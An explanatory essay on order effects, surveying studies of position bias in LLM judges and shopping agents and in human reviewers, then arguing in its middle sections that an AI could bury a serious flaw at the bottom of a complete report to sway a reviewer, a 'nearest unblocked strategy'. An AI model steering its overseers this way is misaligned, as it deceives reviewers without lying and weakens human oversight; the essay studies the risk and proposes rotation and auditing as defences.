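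The same b affects close decisions much more than clear ones. If the two answers are equally good, A's share is 75% in first place and 25% in second. If the content favours A by 99 to 1, the shares are 99.7% and 97.1%. A judge with a constant bias towards first place can therefore reverse many close verdicts but hardly any clear ones when the order is swapped.

### Shopping agents

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave an agent a picture of the page and told it to choose a good product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 pages, placing the products at random and randomly changing prices, ratings and labels.

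The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how often each model would choose each of eight identical products. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
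| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but each favoured a different column, so the best position for a seller depends on which model is choosing. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price rise of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

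Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain text list with no pictures, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A model update could also change the favoured position. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

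In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a simpler choice between two similar products, each open in its own browser tab. They also paid 30 people to make 50 choices each between the same products. The table shows how many percentage points more often models and people chose a product when they viewed it first instead of second. These differences are twice the position effect as defined at the start.

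| Chooser | Similar products | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano's figure of 88.8 means it chose the first product about 94% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the second far more often than the first. The four-point difference among people was not statistically significant.

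This contrast between people and models is less general than the extreme results suggest. People were tested only with products that were merely similar, and in that condition four of the 17 models showed a significant position effect. When the ratings were equal, 13 models did, and 12 of those favoured the second product. People might also rely more on order when ratings are equal, but Cherep and colleagues did not test this.

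*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) also used pairs of products, but attached a sales message such as "Only a few left in stock" to one product and raised that product's price in steps. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the message had little influence. Jev, a newer model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the first product in 60.1% of trials.

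These averages come mostly from trials in which a message or a price difference gave the model a reason to choose one product. When the two products were identical and cost the same, every model chose the first almost every time. For the models most sensitive to price, raising the first product's price above the second's by 3.2% or less was enough to remove this advantage. The difference had to reach 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

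A premium of 3.2% is tiny compared with the doubling of price in the mock store, probably because the store's products also differed in brand, features and ratings. In the test with identical products, only price differed, so a small gap was enough to decide the choice. The size of a position effect measured in money therefore depends heavily on what else the model can compare.

An average can also completely hide a position effect. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. The product with the sales message was first in half the trials, so such a model chooses that product about half the time, as if the message had no effect.

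### Models as judges

Early model judges were often very sensitive to order. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed experiments in which older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, chose between human and AI-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. In the 27 sets of trials that recorded position, it decided a median of 40% of items, with a range of 8% to 84%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one set, while GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another.

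Position bias makes a model's other preferences look weaker than they are. If position decides 40% of a judge's verdicts and the judge prefers AI-written text in 80% of the rest, that text will win only 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time when each pair is shown in both orders.

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether this problem has gone away. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, and kept the summaries of each article nearly equal in length because judges tend to favour longer ones. Four judges then chose between every pair of summaries in both orders, 1,200 pairs each. The researchers ran the test once with the article above the two summaries and once with it below them.

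The table shows how often each judge chose the same place in both orders when it had to pick a winner.

| Judge and layout | First place both times | Second place both times | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article above | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article below | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, article above | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, article below | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
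| GPT-4o-mini, article above | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article below | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article above | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article below | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |

Judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs, but not every reversal shows that a judge favoured a position. With the article below the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b reversed 23.7% of its verdicts, and those reversals favoured the first and second positions almost equally. It chose the first summary 49.5% of the time overall, so it had almost no position effect in that layout, and many of the reversals may have been random. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53.3% of its verdicts, and nearly all of those reversals favoured the first position. It chose the first summary 75.6% of the time.

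In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found much smaller effects in five newer judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 439 questions, each with two answers, one of which an existing dataset marked as better. They measured the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again, to allow for random changes.

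The result was at most six points for the 2026 judges. For the two 2024 judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 37 points for one and 21 for the other. Lukassen and colleagues called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval was above five points. None of the 2026 judges met that standard, though their position effects may not have been zero.

### Why the judges' results differ

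Model generation probably explains much of the difference. Lukassen and colleagues gave old and new judges the same questions, and order affected the new ones far less. The judges in the summary study were from 2024 and 2025, and the two studies had no judges in common.

The summary study also set a harder task, because its summaries covered the same article at the same length and were nearly paraphrases of each other. Lukassen and colleagues paired preferred answers with rejected ones. The answers in these pairs were probably easier to tell apart, though the researchers acknowledge that some rejected answers may have been just as good. If position multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, the same judge would reverse more verdicts on the summaries when the order was swapped. Running the 2026 judges on those summaries would show how much of the improvement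 remains when the choice is close.

Forcing a judge to choose may also make it look less consistent than it is. Forced choices can hide ties. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same split of verdicts, such as 60% to 40%, could come from a judge that would never declare a tie, even if allowed to, or from one that usually would.

Yet in the summary study, letting the judges answer "equal" made them less consistent in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Zarei and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever a judge picked opposite winners in the two orders or declared a tie in only one of them. When the article appeared above the summaries, GPT-5-mini picked opposite winners in 12.8% of pairs, down from 27.1%, but in another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option for only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreements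 rose from 53% to 70%.

Ties are therefore unlikely to explain why the newer judges did better. Lukassen and colleagues also defined a verdict as the answer a judge prefers, so their low figures do not come from counting ties as consistent.

Order still affects some models from 2026. The same study tested eight typed decision models, a class that includes Jev. These models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, which makes them much cheaper than ordinary judges. All eight showed a position effect large enough to count as a bias, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. The effect for Tev1 was 24 points.

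### Long lists and human readers

People may be more sensitive to order than models when a list is long. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models the titles of 48 songs in random order. Each model played 1,440 imaginary listeners with different ages, countries and musical tastes, and each listener picked four songs to read the lyrics of. For most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the picks were spread almost evenly over the 48 positions. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured songs that appeared early in the list.

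The human figures came from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people also chose from 48 unfamiliar songs presented in random order. They favoured songs in early positions far more strongly than most of the models did. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that this is because people lack the mental resources to consider all 48.

The comparison is rough. The people listened to real recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the models read the titles and lyrics of newly generated songs and had to pick exactly four. A fair test would give people and models the same list and the same instructions.

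These results are compatible with the shopping experiment, where people showed only a small, statistically insignificant effect. A person choosing between two products can easily look at both, so the lower one loses little attention, whereas many people stop before the end of a list of 48 songs. A model that receives the whole list as text has every title available, so its position effects are more likely to come from how it compares options than from a failure to reach them. An agent that has to scroll or open more pages could still miss options, as a person might.

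Models that choose evenly from a randomly ordered list may still respond to order when the order means something. In other rounds, Hashemi and colleagues showed the model how many earlier listeners, played by the same model, had recommended each song. For 12 of the 13 models, sorting the songs by these counts and telling the model about the sorting moved its recommendations further from its independent choices than showing the same counts in random order did. The models may have treated a high rank as evidence of quality, as people do when they trust a ranker, or the early places may have become more attractive in a sorted list.

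### What may cause the effect inside a model

One proposed cause is causal attention, used in most language models, which lets a model draw only on earlier words when it processes each word. Zarei and colleagues cite research showing that this biases models towards earlier positions. They also cite work showing that models use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle.

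The favoured position seems to depend on the task and the layout of the prompt as well as on the model, so a fixed preference for early text cannot explain the results by itself. In seven of the eight rows of the summary table, the judge more often favoured the position next to the article, which was the first when the article was above the summaries and the second when it was below them. In different studies, GPT-4o mini favoured the first of two product descriptions and the early titles in the list of songs, but the second of two product pages with equal ratings and the second of two summaries.

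Another explanation is that models rely on position when they find little else to distinguish the options. Several results are consistent with this. For example, in the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, making the prices equal as well as the ratings increased the position effect in 14 of the 17 models, with the same pairs of products. Among the typed decision models, irrelevant changes such as a swap reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

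Zarei and colleagues also think that position decides the choice when two summaries are hard to tell apart, but their data give this little direct support. If they were right, the pairs with reversed verdicts should be more alike than the others. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and the consistent ones 0.868, a negligible difference. The researchers reply that nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a constant preference for one position would reverse close verdicts most often even if the model had no special rule for ties.

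Training also matters, though researchers cannot yet say how. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two of the typed decision models, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Both showed a position bias in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, while Qwen3.8-27B itself did not. The extra training could have brought the bias back, but so could the different form of the request, the lack of an explanation or how the software reads the verdict. Separating these possible causes would require changing them one at a time in the same model.

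## When an AI sets the order for a human reviewer

AI models also prepare lists for people. A model might search a program for security flaws, or a contract for risky clauses, and hand its findings to a reviewer, the person who decides what to do about them. The reviewer has the final say, but the AI decides what she sees first. If the AI favoured one decision, it might be able to bring it about by arranging a complete and accurate list in a convenient order. The argument has five premises:

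1. An item's place affects whether a reviewer reads it or picks it.
2. The AI sets the order, and several orders are defensible.
3. An order asserts nothing false, so a rule against false statements does not cover it.
4. Reviewers rarely notice the influence of order.
5. Small shifts add up over many decisions.

If all five are true, an AI that favours an outcome could make it more likely just by choosing the order, without lying or leaving anything out. The argument does not depend on any AI having done this.

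### Twenty findings, one of them serious

Suppose an AI reports 20 findings about a company's software, of which 19 are minor and one is a serious flaw. The reviewer starts at the top, and after each finding there is a one-in-ten chance that she stops reading. She therefore reads finding k with probability

0.9^(k−1)

| Place of the serious finding | Chance that the reviewer reads it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
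| 5 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 38.7% |
| 15 | 22.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% |
| Random (average over all places) | 43.9% |

The average in the last row is (1 − 0.9²⁰) / (20 × 0.1). An AI that wanted the software approved could put the flaw last, which would cut the chance of discovery by 30 percentage points compared with a random order. Putting the flaw first would raise the chance by 56 points, so letting an AI order the list is very useful if it wants the flaw fixed. A reviewer who shuffles every list gives up that benefit.

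The effect of order depends on how soon the reviewer stops reading. If the chance of stopping after each finding were 2% instead of 10%, she would read the last one 68% of the time. If she had to read everything, every figure in the table would be 100% and the order would make no difference.

### Order and what reviewers find

The best evidence on reviewers comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before they go into use. In *First Come First Served*, a study that did not involve AI, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short files. One file wrongly denied a discount to some customers, and another doubled the cost of shipping to Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get the file with the discount error first and the one with the shipping error last, or the reverse.

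People found the discount error much more often when its file came first (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it came last (18 of 50, or 36%). For the shipping error, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Each participant had one error in the first file and the other in the last, so the results can be combined. Of the 50 people who found exactly one error, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Counting people who found both errors, participants found the error in the first file 60 times and the one in the fifth 42 times, or 70% as often. In the example with 20 findings, the reviewer reads the fifth 66% as often as the first, so the assumed rate of decline is realistic for a short list. The experiment used only five files, so it does not establish whether the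 decline continues at that rate through the twentieth item.

Reading every file might not remove the effect. The first file was on participants' screens for about eight and a half minutes on average, and the last for about six. Many people who missed an error in the last file had probably looked at it, but less carefully.

Two other experiments made sure that people saw every item, and their results differ. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had people review boxes that an invented AI had drawn to mark the face in blurred photographs. They had six seconds per photograph to confirm the box or move it. In the first of two studies, 359 people checked 40 photographs, and the AI was right on 60% of them. One group saw most of the AI's mistakes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them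 spread evenly.

The order made little difference to how well people corrected the boxes. The clearest effect was on wrong boxes in difficult photographs, where participants' final boxes overlapped the AI's by 19% on average if most mistakes had come early, and by 24% if they had come late or been spread evenly. Early mistakes seem to have made people slightly more suspicious, but giving the AI a chance to build trust before most of its mistakes didn't make people follow its wrong boxes more closely than spreading the mistakes evenly. In a second study of 354 people, the AI supposedly received an update halfway through, and its earlier performance had no effect on how far people agreed with it afterwards.

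Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a larger effect. They showed 278 people the sellers' descriptions of four Amazon products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half after. The researchers rewrote the summaries to give each product a positive and a negative version. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how far a positive summary raised the rating, or a negative one lowered it, for a person whose earlier rating was average.

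| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

The summary had roughly twice the influence when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. These figures measure the change immediately after people read the summary. Reviews that came next could undo much of that change, so the effect on people's final opinions may be smaller.

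The difference between the two experiments may come from how well people could judge for themselves. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the box is around the face, but participants could not try the camera or the dog leash and had to rely on what they were told. The order of the AI's mistakes also mattered most for difficult photographs. If this explanation is right, order should influence a reviewer who cannot check the findings more than one who can.

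### Choosing among defensible orders

An AI can steer a reviewer through the order of a list only if it can choose between orders. A list of security flaws has several reasonable orders, and the serious flaw may appear in a very different place in each. In the example, the four places might be as follows.

| Order | Place of the serious flaw | Chance that the reviewer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 100% |
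| The AI's confidence in the finding | 7 | 53.1% |
| File name | 12 | 31.4% |
| Date of discovery | 19 | 15.0% |

A reviewer who asked why the list was in date order would get a sensible answer, for example that it showed how the investigation had developed. The reviewer couldn't tell from this one list that the AI had chosen date order because that order buried the flaw.

In many workplaces the AI has less freedom than this, because the software that displays the list sets the order. GitHub and Gerrit, two popular code review tools, show files alphabetically. That limits an AI that only reports on the code, but an AI that writes the code can still affect the order through the file names it chooses. Fregnan and colleagues moved the faulty files in their experiment to the first or last position by renaming them.

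Reviewers can also ignore the order. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6% of code reviewers departed from the alphabetical order, often starting with the largest changes. Suppose this share of reviewers read the 20 findings in a random order and the rest started at the top. A serious flaw in last place would have a 27% chance of being read instead of 13.5%, still well below the 44% for a randomly ordered list.

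### Steering people towards a chosen answer

These experiments show that order can affect a reviewer, but nobody in them used order to promote a particular option. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did use it that way in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a participant who was not influenced would choose one about 20% of the time.

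One group used an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. Another talked to an AI model that recommended books, starting with the sponsored one, and described each neutrally. In the other three groups, the model also tried to persuade people to buy the sponsored books.

| Method | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
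| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% |
| Chat with persuasion, sponsorship disclosed | 55.5% |
| Chat with persuasion, model told to be subtle | 40.7% |

Order alone had no detectable effect in the search engine. In the chat, it gained the sponsored books a statistically significant 6.8 points over chance, but the search and chat results did not differ significantly from each other. Persuasive text gained the books 41 points. An AI free to write what it liked would therefore have little need to rely on order.

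The search experiment probably understates how much a ranking can affect people's choices. Every page of ten results had two sponsored books at the top, so people who stopped at the first page were no more likely to see a sponsored book than people who read all five. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of order within a page. A ranking that moved unwanted books to the fifth page could have had a much larger effect, because many people would never have seen them.

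The order of reasons can matter as well as the order of options. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a recommendation from one AI, which was right 76% of the time about income and 62% of the time about reoffending. A second AI, GPT-4, wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support or weaken that recommendation. In a first experiment, showing these analyses in random order or all at once did not make people's predictions significantly more accurate than showing none.

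For a second experiment, with 844 people, the researchers built an algorithm to choose which analysis to show next. They first set a target answer for each case by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would have decided alone. They then used data from earlier participants to estimate how each analysis would change the probability of the target answer. The immediate gain from an analysis was

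log (probability of the target after reading it / probability of the target before)

For example, an analysis that raised the probability from 50% to 60% would have a gain of log 1.2, or about 0.18. At each step the algorithm picked the analysis with the largest expected gain, including expected gains from later analyses, and it stopped when no remaining analysis would help.

People who saw the algorithm's choices made significantly more accurate predictions than people who saw the analyses in random order or in order of importance. The algorithm did this by presenting one side of the case. Of the analyses that people saw, 64% supported the AI's recommendation about income when the target agreed with it, compared with 11% when the target was the opposite answer.

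Accuracy rose because the targets were usually right. Li and colleagues warn that it would be "relatively straightforward" to aim the same method at a harmful target, such as harsher decisions about one group of defendants, though they did not test this. Their result also does not isolate the effect of order, because the algorithm showed people only about three of the seven or eight analyses per case, so it decided what to leave out as well as what came first. In a follow-up where every group saw about the same number of analyses, the algorithm still did better, so showing fewer analyses does not explain the gain, but the choice of analyses might. Order and selection are hard to separate in practice, since a reviewer who stops after three items sees only the ones ranked first.

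### What a list asserts

If an AI gives a reviewer a list headed "20 findings", putting the serious flaw last doesn't make the list false, because the heading doesn't describe the order. The same list would be false if the AI added "most important first". The premise that an order asserts nothing therefore fails for any list that the AI presents as sorted by importance. It probably also fails for a list headed "key findings", which suggests that the best material is at the top.

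However, a truthful label does not protect the reviewer, because an AI barred from making false statements can still choose, among several true labels, the one that suits it. For example, the list with the flaw in 19th place could accurately be labeled "in order of discovery."

Readers may also infer meaning from the order of an unlabelled list, as they do with search results. A manager who receives an unlabelled report of security flaws would reasonably expect the worst to come first. An AI that knew this and put the worst flaw last would mislead her without stating anything false. Developers could adopt a rule against misleading people, which would cover such a case.

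The wider rule is harder to apply because someone has to decide which order the reader was entitled to expect. That order is fairly obvious for a security report, but not for a list of arguments for and against a policy. American judges disagree even about which ballot orders are neutral.

Developers could instead require the AI to sort by severity. To bury a serious flaw, the AI would then have to rate it as minor, which is a false statement that the original rule forbids. This is an improvement only if somebody can check the ratings, because otherwise the AI could still mislead the reviewer by rating flaws falsely.

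### The nearest permitted route

The argument about order is a special case of an older idea in AI safety. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if developers forbid an AI's preferred way of reaching a goal but leave the goal in place, the AI may turn to the most similar method that the ban does not cover.

In the article's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers forbid that, so it switches to cocaine. They forbid every drug on the official list, and it starts designing a new one. When they forbid the AI to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so. Each ban works until the AI finds an option just outside it. An article on the forum LessWrong, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, adds that the new strategy may be just as dangerous as the banned one.

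If an AI favours approving software that has a serious flaw, it might tell the human reviewer that there are no serious flaws. If a rule forbids false statements, the AI could leave the flaw out of its report. If another rule requires a complete report, it could put the flaw last.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to arise. The AI must be searching for ways to reach a goal, the range of possible actions must be too large for anyone to check them all, and the developers must be unable to define exactly what they want. In the example, the orders that matter are few enough to check, because only the place of the serious flaw matters and it has just 20 possible places, even though 20 findings can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion ways. If the developers know what counts as serious, a rule that serious findings come first leaves the AI no similar order to switch to, and it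 would have to use something else, such as the wording.

Wording may have been a more attractive way to steer a reviewer than order. When Salvi and colleagues told models to promote sponsored books, the models seldom made things up, and did so only three percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. Much more often, they added doubts and warnings to the descriptions of the other books, or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. These two practices were the strongest predictors of whether a customer chose a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally. This persuasion was far more effective than order, and a ban on false statements would probably leave most of it in place.

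Some people doubt that developers would ever create the problem. One commenter on the Arbital article argued that a system built to maximise a goal with a list of exceptions is so obviously doomed that sensible people will not build it. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up searching for the best way to reach some goal, whatever their designers intended. A commenter on the LessWrong article argued that the people who correct today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general fixes. Neither side has evidence from lists of findings. The argument about order assumes only that an AI has some tendency to favour one decision and some freedom over the order.

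### Whether reviewers notice

Almost nobody in the book experiment could say which books the order had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each participant by the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The average was 2.9% for the search engine and 3.6% for the chat that promoted books by order alone.

These average scores of about 3% imply that roughly one person in ten reported a bias, since those who did averaged 24.4% in search and 37.6% in chat. Most of them named the wrong books. The low scores are less alarming because order had hardly influenced these participants, so there was little for them to notice. But in the chat with persuasion, where the influence was large, the average score was still only 17.9%.

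Fregnan and colleagues asked their participants whether the position of each error had affected their ability to find it. For the discount error, 72.6% said no, which the researchers saw as a mismatch between what developers believe and what affects their work. But moving the file changed the share who found the error by 25 percentage points, so it may have changed the result for only about a quarter of participants, and the other three-quarters would have been right to say no. We can't tell from the answers whether the participants who said no were the ones who were unaffected.

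The product experiment provides better evidence because it measured influence separately for each person. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. A review can be helpful by confirming an opinion without changing it, but this is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

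In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 63.9% were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it might, and only 10.2% thought it the best order. But a reviewer who knows about this general risk still can't tell whether it affects the list in front of her, because she sees that list in only one order. Noticing a bias may not protect her either. In the experiments on biased search rankings described earlier, the few people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't.

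### Small shifts over many decisions

If the AI lists a serious flaw eleventh instead of tenth, the chance that the reviewer reads it falls from 38.7% to 34.9%. Over 1,000 reviews with one serious flaw each, about 39 more flaws would go unread. Putting the flaw last every time would be more blatant, and would leave about 304 more unread than random orders would.

Rahman and colleagues make a similar argument about alphabetical order, which shapes every review on a platform such as GitHub. They examined 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects and found that the share of files later involved in fixing a bug rose from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for those in 30th. They call the effect modest, but argue that it could add up to many missed defects over thousands of reviews.

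They also stress that this is an association and that order may not be the cause. The size of the change could also explain it. A file can be 30th only in a change with at least 30 files, and in changes with more than 20 files, over 59% of all files were later involved in a bug fix. Every change has a first file, including changes with ten files, where the rate was only 35.1%. Size alone could therefore produce much or all of the gap. Alphabetical order also sorts files by kind, since tests, for example, tend to come last. Because more than half of all files met the researchers' definition of a bug, the measure probably includes many problems that no reviewer could have caught.

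The premise is mostly arithmetic, so it does not depend on these data, but it holds only if the shifts all favour the same side. Alphabetical order may hide a serious flaw in one review and put one at the top of the next, and these effects tend to cancel out over many reviews. An AI with a consistent preference would push in the same direction every time, making its total influence larger but also easier to find, since comparing 1,000 lists can reveal a pattern that is not visible in one.

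Reviewers may also start to read further down the list if flaws from the bottom keep causing trouble. This is less likely when nobody learns that a flaw was on the list, or when the harm appears years later.

### Deliberate and accidental orders

A serious finding can end up at the bottom of a list in at least three ways. The AI may report findings in the order it found them. Training may have taught it to put good news first, for example because reviewers gave higher ratings to reports that opened pleasantly. Or the AI may predict that the reviewer will stop early, and put the flaw near the end so that she misses it. Only the last is deliberate, but the chance that she reads a flaw in 20th place is 13.5% in all three cases.

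Accidental preferences for certain positions are common. The shopping agents in the last section favoured particular rows and columns although they had nothing to gain from it. But an accidental order can still serve an interest. If reports that lead to approval get higher ratings, training will strengthen whatever order leads to approval, even if the AI never represents approval as a goal.

Changing who benefits would help separate these explanations. An AI that reports findings in the order it came across them should put a flaw in its own code near the end no more often than a flaw in somebody else's. If it puts only its own flaws there, who benefits is affecting the order, but this does not show whether the AI planned it. A further test would be to tell the AI that the reviewer reads from the bottom up. An AI planning around her habits should then move the flaw away from the end, whereas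 one with a fixed habit of putting good news first should leave it there. Even this would not be conclusive, because training could also have taught the AI to adjust to different readers without any plan.

Developers can correct a fixed habit in how an AI orders items by changing the instructions or sorting the list afterwards. But an AI that is pursuing an outcome may respond to the same correction by finding another way to achieve it, a problem known as the nearest unblocked strategy.

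No one appears to have shown that a deployed AI system orders findings in its own interest. In most of these experiments the researchers chose the order, and in the one by Li and colleagues an algorithm chose it to meet targets the researchers had set. None of the experiments gave a model a stake in the reviewer's decision and then let it order the list. The closest real cases involve companies' interests. The European Commission, for example, found that Google's search pages favoured Google's own services.

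## Shuffling, rotating and auditing the order

Some option has to come first in a list, but it can be a different one each time. In the search experiments, warning readers about a biased order only partly protected them, so most remedies change the order itself or the way people judge the options.

### Sharing out first place

Rotation puts each option in each position equally often. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are running in a district with three precincts, and 3% of voters choose whichever candidate is listed first.

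| Precinct | Voters | First | Second | Third | Extra votes for the first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Ash | Birch | Cedar | 150 |
| 2 | 3,000 | Birch | Cedar | Ash | 90 |
| 3 | 2,000 | Cedar | Ash | Birch | 60 |

Each name appears in each position once. If the precincts were equal in size, each candidate would get 100 extra votes and nobody would gain an advantage. But Ash is listed first in the largest precinct and so gets 90 more extra votes than Cedar, or 0.9% of all votes cast. A fixed order with Ash first would have given Ash all 300 extra votes.

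Officials can reduce this remainder by basing the rotation on the number of registered voters instead of precincts, as they do under the Minnesota Legislature's *Candidate Rotation Algorithm*. They also draw the initial order by lot, so nobody chooses who gets any leftover advantage. Turnout can still differ between precincts, and the numbers may not divide evenly. With seven candidates and California's 80 districts, for example, three candidates are listed first in 12 districts each and four in 11 each.

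The Australian Capital Territory largely avoids the problem of unequal precincts by changing the order from one ballot paper to the next. According to Elections ACT's *Ballot papers*, it prints 60 versions for each five-member electorate. Five versions could put each of five names first equally often, but the order of the other names also matters because voters rank the candidates, and some simply number them from top to bottom.

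Voters who number straight down the paper can still give one candidate an advantage when only the three orders in the table are used. Suppose equal numbers of these voters get each order, and Ash is eliminated. Those whose papers were headed by Ash now support Birch, who is listed second, so Birch ends up with two-thirds of these votes and Cedar with one-third. Printing all six possible orders solves this, because Cedar is second on half of the papers headed by Ash.

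In 2008 the Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Robson rotation discussion paper* discussed adding more versions of the ballot paper to reduce the advantage that a good position still gave. According to the commission's summary of responses, one respondent supported doubling the number of versions, while Hobart City Council wanted no change for local elections. More versions cost more to prepare and may confuse voters. In partisan elections, only 12 of the 50 American states rotate or otherwise randomise the order of names between areas, according to the Center for Survey Methodology's *Candidate Name Order Project*.

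A single random draw for the whole electorate is simpler and gives every candidate the same chance of coming first, but the candidate drawn first keeps the whole advantage, 300 votes in the example. New Jersey typically uses one hand draw for each voting jurisdiction, as Biryukov (2026) reports in *Critics of county line celebrate end of yearslong legal fight*. The campaigners who defeated the county line now want electronic draws and rotation.

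Drawing the ballot order separately in each county is a compromise. If Texas's 254 counties were equal in size and two candidates were running, each candidate would usually come first in 44% to 56% of the counties. The imbalance across voters could be larger in practice, because a few big counties can contain many of them.

### Whether the draws were random

A random draw is fair only if officials carry it out properly. Texas requires a random order in each county's primaries, but Darren Grant found that the orders in 2014 were not always random. In the Democratic runoff for the US Senate, David Alameel was listed first nearly three-quarters of the time and Kesha Rogers about one-quarter, according to *SHSU Study Reveals Texas Ballot Order Not Randomized As Required* (2016), a Today@Sam article from Grant's university. Fair draws in so many counties would almost never produce such an uneven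 split. *Testing for Bias in Order Assignment* (2018) examined five races in the state's 2016 Republican primary and found significant evidence of bias in four.

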